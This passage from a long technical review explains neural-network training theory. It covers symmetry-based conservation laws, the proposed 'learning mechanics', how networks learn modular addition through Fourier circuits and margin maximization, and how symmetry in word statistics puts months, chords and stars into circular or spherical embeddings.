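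The laws differ in how much they predict. The sums of the weights before the softmax decay at a rate set by the weight decay, so one can calculate their whole course before training starts. With strong momentum they oscillate, as the equations predict. For the quantities made of squared weights, however, the calculation needs the sizes of the gradients, which Kunin and colleagues had to measure during training, so it is closer to bookkeeping than to prediction. Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the attention laws through a long training run of a language model. The laws held approximately while the model learned, but for some groups of weights they became less accurate as training went on.

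### Why the laws are exact and uninformative

Judged by its logic, this is a principle theory. The derivation starts from a symmetry, without identifying what the neurons do. For a given architecture, the result holds for any data and starting weights. It also has no adjustable parts, so if a conserved quantity drifts, the assumption of infinitely small steps or of plain gradient descent must have failed.

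The premise, though, comes from a formula that people wrote, whereas the ban on perpetual motion comes from experience. Nobody had to discover that b·a·x stays the same when a doubles and b halves. The law is more certain than any physical principle, but only because the designers of the architecture supplied its premise.

For the same reason, it gives almost no information about what a network has learned. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, look for quantities that gradient flow conserves for any dataset. The same laws therefore hold for a network trained on photographs and a copy trained on noise. In the two-weight example, the output depends only on the product of a and b, which the data determine, while the law determines only how that product is divided between the two weights.

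It does not rule out any function. For any product, some pair of weights has that product and also satisfies a² − b² = 3. Similarly, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one can rescale each neuron that contributes to the output to give its conserved quantity any value, without changing what the network computes. There are also few laws relative to the number of weights. Such a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 100 outputs has 20,000 weights (ignoring biases) and only 100 independent conservation laws.

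The laws may still matter indirectly. Many different functions can fit the same training data, and the starting weights influence which one a large network learns. Conserved quantities are one way the starting weights can affect the trained network. Nguyen and Montúfar work through a simple regression task in which the initial values determine how strongly each learned weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

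The symmetry also means that the size of a single weight has little meaning on its own, since weights of 2 and 1 have the same effect as weights of 4 and ½. An explanation of a circuit that depends on one weight being large could therefore fail after a rescaling that doesn't change the network's behaviour.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues count the conservation laws as evidence for something much broader, a mathematical theory of training that they call learning mechanics. It would predict coarse quantities, such as the average loss, and would not try to follow each weight. They give five lines of evidence and compare each to something in physics:

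- **Solvable cases.** Physicists learned a lot from the hydrogen atom, and researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without nonlinearities, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Some other networks provably approach the solution with the largest margin between right and wrong answers.
- **Limits.** Gases are easier to describe when the number of molecules is infinite, and networks are easier to describe when their layers are infinitely wide. Work on this limit revealed two styles of training, "lazy" and "rich". Simon and colleagues illustrate them by training a network of 200 hidden neurons to imitate one with three. When they scaled its output down, its neurons moved and clustered around the three directions they had to learn. When they scaled the output up, the neurons hardly moved, although the loss still fell.
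- **Simple empirical laws.** As with Boyle's law for gases, people found some regularities before they could explain them. A language model's loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the computing power and the size of the model.
- **Settings that can be understood separately.** Engineers use the Reynolds number to tell whether a flow will be turbulent without solving its equations. In a similar spirit, a scaling method called μP lets engineers tune the step size on a narrow, cheap network and reuse it on a wide one.
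- **Universal behaviour.** Different materials can behave alike near a phase transition. Image generators with different architectures have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and there is some evidence that networks' internal representations also become more alike as they improve.

This is physics in a broad sense, but most of it is not a principle theory. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to start from "a first-principles description of neural network training", meaning the architecture, the data and the rule that updates the weights. Deriving a whole network's behaviour from the rule for its weights is more like the kinetic theory of gases than like thermodynamics. Scaling laws could become principles if researchers deduced further results from them. But researchers are still trying to explain these laws, and Simon and colleagues say no theory can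 reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues also use "bottom-up" and "top-down" differently from interpretability researchers. For them, a bottom-up theory starts from first-principles mathematics, and a top-down theory starts from an observation and tries to explain it. Interpretability researchers call reverse-engineering a trained network bottom-up, but it might well count as top-down in this sense because it starts from observations. The conservation laws are also hard to classify. Simon and colleagues list them among top-down results because people first noticed them as a curiosity of linear networks, yet the proof needs only the architecture and the training rule.

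Their comparison of circuit research to biology is more helpful. They describe this research as largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement, which they consider natural because nobody can write down a formula for something like "looks like a dog". A mechanics of learning would be quantitative but too low-level to deal with meaning. It could still test assumptions that circuit researchers rely on, such as that features correspond to directions in a network's activations. It might also explain how circuits form during training, much as evolution explains why organisms have the organs they do. In return, circuit researchers would supply phenomena to explain. Simon and colleagues add a third level, psychology, for a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

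### How good is the case for it?

Simon and colleagues respond to the complaint that decades of theory have produced little by arguing that successful deep learning is recent and that theorists now have far more to measure. They agree that current theory is far from explaining large language models, but think "local" theories of individual parts, such as μP, are already useful. They tell those who want a theory of data instead that both are necessary. They doubt that AI working in isolation will suddenly solve the problem, and argue that overseeing AI systems will require a theory that people can understand.

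*Quick Paper Review*, a sympathetic but sceptical response posted online, accepts that there will probably be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that people already knew. μP is the main exception in the reviewer's view, but one can also get such rules by experiment or from simple toy models. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with large language models. The reviewer also sees no hope that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithm inside any particular network.

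That last point seems right, and the conservation laws are a clear example. But it is less damaging than it sounds, because Simon and colleagues never promise to find those algorithms. They leave that work to circuit research. The complaint about usefulness is more serious, because usefulness is one of their stated goals. Kunin and colleagues' results on VGG-16 are accurate, but knowing the sum of some weights in advance does not obviously help anyone build or understand a classifier.

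A commenter on the review instead suggests that if such sophisticated theory has so much trouble connecting with the best models, the complexity that matters may be in the data and not in the learning process. The reviewer replies that the network must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and mentions a 2016 result that networks can also fit random labels. A network that memorises random labels does not generalise, yet its architecture has the same symmetries as one trained on real labels. A symmetry argument would therefore have to include some structure of the data or the task to explain what a network has learned.

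## Modular addition: a circuit found by hand and a proof of why it appears

Modular addition has a structure simple enough to use in a symmetry argument. It works like addition on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the numbers start again after 12. In general, the task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and find the remainder after dividing the sum by p.

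Researchers have explained networks trained on modular addition in two ways. In early 2023, one group reverse-engineered such a network and found the circuit that does the addition. Later that year, another group proved that in a simpler network the best possible weights have the same kind of structure.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on addition modulo p = 113. It had one attention layer followed by a layer of 512 neurons. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn even their order from examples. The training data contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

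The network soon answered its training questions perfectly but did badly on questions left out of training. It got those right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement grokking.

Inside the finished network, each number has a place on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times one goes around the circle while counting from 0 to p. The embedding, which is the network's first step, turns a into the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention layer and the neurons then combine the two angles:

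cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, the output layer gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The case where a + b exceeds p needs no special handling, because a full turn of the circle brings the angle back to where it was.

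For example, if p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. Only three frequencies are distinct, since k = 4, 5 and 6 give the same scores as k = 3, 2 and 1.

| Frequency | Score of 2 (correct) | Score of 1 and 3 | Score of 0 and 4 | Score of 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
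| Total | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone puts the right answer ahead by only 0.38. Together, the frequencies put it ahead by 3.5, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at another.

With p = 113, a single frequency would score the right answer only about 0.0015 above the best wrong one. The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

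### The evidence for the circuit

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns in the weights and activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for at least 85% of the neuron's variation. The weights connecting the neurons to the scores reduced almost entirely to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's output over all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

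They then found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.73).

Nanda and colleagues tested what the 433 neurons do, not just whether they matter, by replacing them with the formulas meant to describe them. The loss rose by only 3%, and the accuracy did not change.

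After identifying the circuit, the researchers measured how much of it existed at each point in training. It grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still failed on new questions. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks did not grok.

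*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism. But the measures require knowing the finished circuit first, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### The clock and the pizza

The formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) multiply a term that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention makes such products possible. To find out what happens without them, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a standard transformer with p = 59 and another with attention fixed so that it could only add the two embeddings.

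Both networks learned the task and represented the numbers as points on circles, but the second network used a different method. It averaged the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their average is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 15° gives 30°, which is one o'clock, the correct answer to 10 + 3.

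This works in general because the average points either along half the sum of the two angles or in the opposite direction, and doubling the angle gives the same result for both. The network doubles the angle using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which requires only absolute values, and ReLU neurons produce these easily. Zhong and colleagues call the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza, since the answer depends on which slice of the disc contains the average.

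The Pizza gives each candidate the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre. This distance is zero when a and b are opposite each other, so their average doesn't indicate their sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The Clock doesn't have this weakness, so we should expect the two methods to make different errors.

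To see these errors, Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings down to a single circle. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of the questions right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because different circles produce errors on different pairs of numbers. The standard transformer still got every question right with three circles.

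They also trained networks with attention between fixed and normal. One-layer networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock as the attention became more normal, and wider networks switched later. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once. Among networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer had clean circles in their embeddings, compared with about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

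Nanda and colleagues' circuit is one method that networks learn for modular addition, and finding a circle does not show which method a network uses. The names of months also form a circle in language models, because of how often words occur together.

### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is roughly a set of operations where doing one and then another always equals a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the Clock to any group with finitely many operations.

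Their algorithm uses representations, each of which assigns a matrix to every operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to carrying out the two operations in turn. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is a separate representation. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it multiplies that product by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. The sum is largest when this second product is the identity matrix, which means c is the right answer.

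In a network trained to combine reorderings of five objects, two representations explained 85% of the variation in the scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the main matrix product from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Chughtai and colleagues used this algorithm to test universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. They found signs of the algorithm in two architectures and seven groups. But when they trained networks on the same group 50 times, changing only the random seed, the networks learned different representations, and the number of representations also varied. They took these results as evidence for a weak form of universality, in which networks learn circuits from the same family, and against a strong form, in which they learn the same circuits.

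Even the weak form is disputed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount that Dashiell Stander's group later studied networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and concluded that the networks used a different kind of circuit, based on dividing the operations into equal-sized classes called cosets. The two groups disagreed about what the network was doing even though both could inspect every weight.

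### A proof about the best weights

The circuit explains how a network gets from 3 and 6 to 2, but not why training produced rotations instead of, say, a lookup table. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) addressed the second question in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*.

They studied a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, each of which squares its input. A neuron has p weights u for the first number, p weights v for the second and p weights w for the answers. The score of the answer c is the sum over all neurons of

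(u_a + v_b)² · w_c.

The lead on a question is the score of the right answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. A network's margin is its smallest lead across all p² questions, so a positive margin means the network answers every question correctly.

Doubling every weight would make the margin eight times larger without improving any answer, so a fair comparison must fix the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues measure this size with the L₂,₃ norm. For each neuron, they take the square root of the sum of its squared weights and cube it. They then add the cubes across neurons and take the cube root of the total.

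Their theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. At a fixed size of 1, the largest possible margin is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

In every network that reaches it, each active neuron uses one frequency k, and its weights are waves of the same height:

u_a = λ cos(2πka/p + φ_u)

v_b = λ cos(2πkb/p + φ_v)

w_c = λ cos(2πkc/p + φ_w),

where the shifts satisfy φ_u + φ_v = φ_w. In addition, every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. For p = 113, this means 56 frequencies, and the theorem applies from 448 neurons upwards.

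The link to training comes from an earlier result by Colin Wei and colleagues. When a network is trained with a small penalty on the size of its weights, the margin of the best possible weights, relative to their size, approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Gradient descent might not find these weights, so Morwani and colleagues also ran experiments.

In a network with 500 squaring neurons, p = 71 and an L₂,₃ penalty, the margin approached the predicted value, and almost every neuron used a single frequency. With ReLU neurons and a more ordinary penalty, the main frequency accounted for about 90% of the strength of a typical neuron's input weights. All the frequencies appeared in both networks.

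### How the proof works

A network has the largest possible margin if there is a mixture of questions that meets two conditions. No other mixture gives this network a smaller average lead, and no other network of the same size has a larger average lead on this mixture. By the first condition, the network's average lead on the mixture equals its smallest lead on any question. By the second, a rival's average lead on the mixture is at most that large. Since a rival's smallest lead cannot exceed its average lead, it cannot exceed the first network's smallest lead either.

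Morwani and colleagues call such a combination a certificate pair. The task's symmetry helps to find one. Raising a by one also raises the right answer by one, so no question is special, and a natural guess for the examiner's mixture is to ask all questions equally often.

The next step is to compare the right answer with the average of the wrong answers instead of the best one. This can only make the lead look larger, but it turns the average lead into a sum with one term for each neuron, so one can look for the best neuron separately. If û(j) stands for how much of the frequency j the weights u contain, a neuron contributes

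(2 / ((p − 1)p²)) · Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where the sum runs over all frequencies except zero.

The size limit applies to the sum of the squares of these quantities, but the contribution depends on products of three of them, so a neuron contributes most when it uses a single frequency. A neuron that divides its allowed sum of squares equally between two frequencies contributes 2 × (1/2)^(3/2), or about 71%, of what it could contribute with one.

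The shortcut makes no difference only if all the wrong answers tie, so these neurons have to form a network in which they do. In the table for p = 7, the wrong answers tie at −0.50 when all three frequencies have equal weight and would not tie if one were missing, so the best network contains every frequency.

### The lookup table

Morwani and colleagues describe a very different network that also gets every answer right. It has two neurons for each of the p² questions. For the question (a, b), both neurons receive two signals. One signal is 1 if the first number is a, the other is 1 if the second number is b, and each is otherwise 0. One neuron squares the sum of the signals, and the other squares their difference. The network subtracts the second square from the first and divides by four, which gives (4 − 0)/4 = 1 if both signals are 1 and (1 − 1)/4 = 0 if only one is. So each pair of neurons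 responds to a single question and adds 1 to the score of its answer.

This is a lookup table that would work just as well if the answers were random, and its weights contain all frequencies equally. The theorem rules it out as the best solution because its margin is too small. Even with the most favourable scaling of its weights, the margin is 2/(3√3 · p²). For p = 113, that is about 13% of the maximum, and the table needs 25,538 neurons.

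The lookup table also shows that symmetry alone explains little. The table handles all questions the same way, so it has the same symmetry as the task. Waves are a convenient way to describe anything with this symmetry, but each neuron uses a single wave because the size of the weights is limited.

### Five frequencies or fifty-six

The theorem and the circuit involve the same kind of waves, but the theorem requires all 56 frequencies for p = 113, while the transformer used five. Morwani and colleagues have a similar theorem for other groups. For the group of reorderings of five objects, it requires every representation except the trivial one. In Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs on that group, most networks learned two representations, and none learned the largest.

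This does not contradict the theorem, because the networks are different. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had attention, ReLU neurons and a learned embedding, and they trained it with ordinary weight decay.

The neurons don't seem to have to square their inputs. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with ReLU neurons, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still answered everything correctly with squares or absolute values, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of random guessing for p = 23. The network needs a neuron function with a part that stays the same when the input changes sign, which both ReLU and squaring have.

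McCracken and colleagues found that plain networks without a learned embedding use every frequency, as the theorem requires. Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduced the number of frequencies. This smaller number grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, across moduli spanning several orders of magnitude.

They also proved that so few can be enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

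m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113 and δ = 0.2, six random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 1.2. For a modulus of a million, 16 are enough. A single frequency can be enough if the network is wide. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that single-frequency ReLU neurons with random shifts give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows, for any choice of frequencies.

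These results show that a few frequencies are enough to answer correctly, but they don't fully explain why a network trained with a learned embedding uses only a few, since more frequencies would still give a larger margin.

### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken and colleagues also argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the plain networks all carry out the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3 and a remainder of 3 after division by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set, and only one number is in both sets.

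A prime such as 113 cannot be split up like this, but a network can do something similar with frequencies. On the circle for each frequency, the neurons respond to the right answer and its neighbours. In the example with p = 7, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3 at the first frequency, 5 and 6 at the second, and 0 and 4 at the third, so only 2 is in all three neighbourhoods.

When McCracken and colleagues relabelled the numbers to give every neuron a frequency of 1, the neurons from the three kinds of network looked alike.

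This fairly describes what the networks have in common, but predicting which questions a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza. Whether networks "share an algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the description includes, and McCracken and colleagues include less than Zhong and colleagues do.

### How training gets there

A proof about the best weights doesn't show how training reaches them. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for networks with one hidden layer that start with very small weights. The loss in these networks tends to fall in steps separated by long plateaus.

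During a plateau, most neurons are too weak to affect the output. Each of these slowly turns towards the direction that best matches the remaining error. Eventually one grows quickly and joins the active neurons, which adjust together until the loss stops falling. The process repeats with the error that is left.

To apply this to modular addition, Kunin and colleagues encoded the number *a* as a fixed pattern shifted by *a* places. Such a pattern contains some frequencies more strongly than others. They showed that the network should learn the frequencies in order of strength, starting with the strongest. They estimated that the waiting time scales with the inverse cube of the strength, so a frequency half as strong takes about eight times as long. In an experiment with *p* = 20, they gave the frequencies 1, 3 and 5 strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order.

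In most other studies, the input for each number is a single 1 in its own position. This pattern contains all frequencies equally, so the theory does not favour any of them. He and colleagues show what determines which frequency a neuron learns in that case. A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all frequencies, and training makes each of them grow. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger, and if the shift of its output wave closely matches the sum of the shifts of its two input waves, which is the condition in Morwani and colleagues' theorem. Small early advantages increase quickly until one frequency dominates the neuron.

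He and colleagues proved this for squaring neurons with small starting weights. The proof gives some support to an earlier suggestion by Chughtai and colleagues that the features a network will learn might be predictable from its starting weights. In a wide network, different neurons settle on different frequencies, so together they cover all of them. When He and colleagues held back some of the data, the network first memorised its training questions with impure waves. Weight decay later removed the weaker frequencies, and the network began to generalise.

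Similar structures appear in somewhat harder tasks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports one frequency per neuron in a network that adds pairs of numbers, with the first entries added modulo 3 and the second modulo 5. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model trained on multi-step arithmetic in which one neuron matched the theoretical wave for its frequency almost perfectly. Researchers have also found Fourier features in large language models that do ordinary addition.

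### Principle, constructive or neither

The circuit is a constructive explanation whose parts are embeddings and neurons that follow waves. It has the adaptability that Einstein credited to constructive theories. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant, the Clock no longer fitted the network, but they could keep the circles and replace the step that combines them.

Kunin and colleagues, like He and colleagues, explain why training produced this circuit by following how the weight-update rule acts on each neuron. This approach is also constructive, so explaining why a circuit appears does not automatically require a principle theory.

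Morwani and colleagues' theorem looks more like a principle theory, because they derive the form of the weights from a general condition without examining a trained network. They also write of "the principle of margin maximization". But nobody has shown empirically that trained networks maximise their margins, so the theorem gives an optimality explanation rather than a principle explanation.

Morwani and colleagues chose the L₂,₃ penalty used in training, and they could check both the size of the margin and the shape of the weights against the theorem. This makes their explanation easier to refute than most optimality explanations. For example, one can nearly always save an optimality explanation of a brain or an eye by adding a hidden penalty. But the L₂,₃ penalty is unusual, which limits how widely the explanation applies. He and colleagues count it among the non-standard assumptions that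 left a gap in the theory of ordinary training.

The theorem is less general than the conservation laws, which hold for any data. It applies only to the addition table and other groups, but it gives a reason to expect the network to learn the waves rather than the lookup table.

Still, Morwani and colleagues set out to explain features that Nanda and colleagues had already found, so they knew what they had to derive. The better test is what else one can predict from the theorem. These predictions include the exact margin and the presence of every frequency, although the second fails once a network learns its own embedding. Kunin and colleagues' result does well on this test because it specifies how the order of learning will change when someone changes the encoding of the numbers.

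## Months on a circle: geometry derived from the symmetry of word counts

In modular addition, the symmetry belonged to a task that researchers had chosen. Language models are not given the task of arranging the months of the year, but several represent them on a circle in calendar order. That circle can now be derived from a symmetry in ordinary text.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, three of the 1,000 groups showed circles, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth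 century, each in order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

### From word counts to positions

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle for word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. An embedding method such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector (a list of numbers), learned only from which words occur near each other.

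Let P_i be the probability of the word i, and P_ij the probability of finding i and j close together. The method depends on a table M with one entry for each pair of words:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

The entry is zero if two words occur together as often as chance would predict. If they occur together twice as often as that, it is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

Training adjusts vectors so that their inner products match these entries. (The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.) The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M, which are the lists of numbers that M only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. Each coordinate of the embedding is an eigenvector multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. If the embedding has room for only a few coordinates, it keeps those with the largest eigenvalues.

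Karkada and colleagues found that the entry of M for two months depends mainly on the interval between them. January and February have about the same entry as November and December. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the table nearly unchanged.

Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. The row for winter is then 1, 0.2, −0.4, 0.2, and each later row is the same list shifted by one place. One eigenvector is (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and multiplying it by the spring row gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the table stretches it by 1.4. The full embedding is:

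| Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.84 | 0 | −0.84 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

The first two rows place the seasons on a circle of radius 0.84, in the right order. The third row is the same for every season, so subtracting the average removes it. The last row raises winter and summer slightly and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. As a check, the inner product of winter and summer is −0.70 + 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.40, as it should be.

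The eigenvalue 1.4 appears twice because of the symmetry. Shifting the seasons by one turns (1, 0, −1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, −1), and since the shift does not change the table, both vectors must have the same eigenvalue. This would be true whatever the three numbers were.

The symmetry does not guarantee that this pair is the strongest. A circle appears in the leading dimensions only if words for nearby times also occur together more often than words for distant times. If neighbours instead had the entry −0.4 and opposites 0.2, the pair would have the eigenvalue 0.8, and the alternating pattern in the last row would have 2.0. Winter and summer would then sit together at one end of the main direction, with spring and autumn at the other.

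With twelve months, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines that complete 1, 2, 3 or more waves per year. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months fades roughly exponentially with the interval, in which case the height of the wave with n cycles per year is proportional to

1 / √(1 + π²n²σ²),

where σ measures how slowly the association fades. The slowest wave is the tallest, so the two strongest dimensions form a circle. The next wave produces a saddle like the one in the example, which researchers call a "Pringle" after the crisp.

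### How well the prediction fits

Karkada and colleagues counted words in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000. They estimated σ from the counts and compared the predicted shape with trained word embeddings and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The shapes and the relative heights of the waves agreed well. The absolute heights usually did not, because the simple version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

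"May" sits off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. Gemma also misplaces it when the prompt is only that word, but when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion fades from layer to layer. Word embeddings cannot make this correction because they have only one vector per word.

Years do not repeat, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them instead of a loop. The embeddings follow this curve but have kinks at the two world wars, where the word counts also break the symmetry because Wikipedia discusses those years so much.

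### Erasing the counts between months

The circle does not depend only on how often months occur together, because it survived when Karkada and colleagues erased those counts. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers instead edited the table, setting every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still had the months on a circle in the right order (leaving out May), and their inner products came close to the erased entries.

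The circle persists because many other words carry information about the time of year. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August".

To show how this works, we can add four helper words to the seasons example, say "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", and give each exactly the same associations as its season. If we then set all 16 entries between seasons to zero and keep only the two strongest dimensions, the repeated eigenvalue falls from 2.8 to about 2.27. The seasons still form a circle in the right order, but its radius falls from 0.84 to 0.56. Two dimensions are too few to reproduce the zeros exactly, so the seasons' positions are determined by their associations with the helper words.

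In a real vocabulary, seasonal words greatly outnumber the months. Karkada and colleagues prove that the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The month–month counts fill only 144 entries in the table, so erasing them has less and less effect as the vocabulary grows. In a smaller experiment with those counts removed, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

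This result strengthens the theory but changes its starting point, because the symmetry between the months themselves is not necessary. In the fuller account, each seasonal word is most common at one time of year and becomes less common away from it. How often two such words occur together then depends only on the gap between their peak times, so the symmetry of the counts follows from a hidden variable, the time of year.

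### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, prove a similar result for many symmetries besides a shift around the calendar. If the operations of a group leave the counts unchanged, the coordinates of the embedding are entries of the group's representation matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had found the same kind of matrices in networks trained to combine group operations. In the 2026 result, the group only describes a pattern in the data, and the network never has to combine operations.

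Storan and colleagues tested this on months, musical chords and stars. They rotated the predicted positions to best fit the measured ones, then averaged the cosine of the angle between each predicted position and its measured one. A perfect match scores 1. Randomly relabelled items score above zero because of the fitting step.

| Items | Source | Variation explained by the symmetry | Match | Match after random relabelling |
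|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 87% | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords | 371 chorales by Bach | 82% | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords | Activations of ChordBERT, a small model trained on chord sequences | not given | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Stars and constellations | Four astronomy books | not given | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Stars and constellations | Activations of Mistral Large 2, a language model | 49% | 0.92 | 0.12 |

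Storan and colleagues kept only the 16% of occurrences of "may" that looked like dates, which raised the match for months from 0.90 to 0.96. Even then, the symmetry is only approximate. The two largest eigenvalues are 2.17 and 1.59, whereas an exact symmetry would make them equal.

For chords, the items are the 12 major and 12 minor triads. One can transpose them all by the same number of semitones, or turn the music upside down, which swaps major and minor. If neither change affects the counts, the major and minor chords should lie on two interleaved circles, and they do. In the strongest pair of dimensions, a chord moves five twelfths of a turn for each semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, so it moves a chord 35 twelfths of a turn, one twelfth short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, as in the circle of fifths that musicians use. The symmetry also allows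 a circle in which neighbours are a semitone apart, and the counts from Bach's music determine which circle is strongest.

The chorales also provide the best evidence that the symmetry is useful in the way principles are supposed to be for someone choosing between models. The symmetry reduces the full table of chord counts from 300 independent numbers to 19. When Storan and colleagues fitted the symmetric version to only 12 chorales, it predicted the embeddings of unseen chorales with a match of 0.89. The raw counts needed about 50 chorales to do as well.

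The stars are a harder case. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere that resembles the night sky. If the similarity of two stars depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The simplest harmonics give the sphere itself, but the theory also predicts more finely varying patterns in further dimensions. Storan and colleagues found the next set in Mistral Large 2, with a match of 0.73 against 0.17 for random relabelling. They found the expected order of patterns in five of the seven models they examined.

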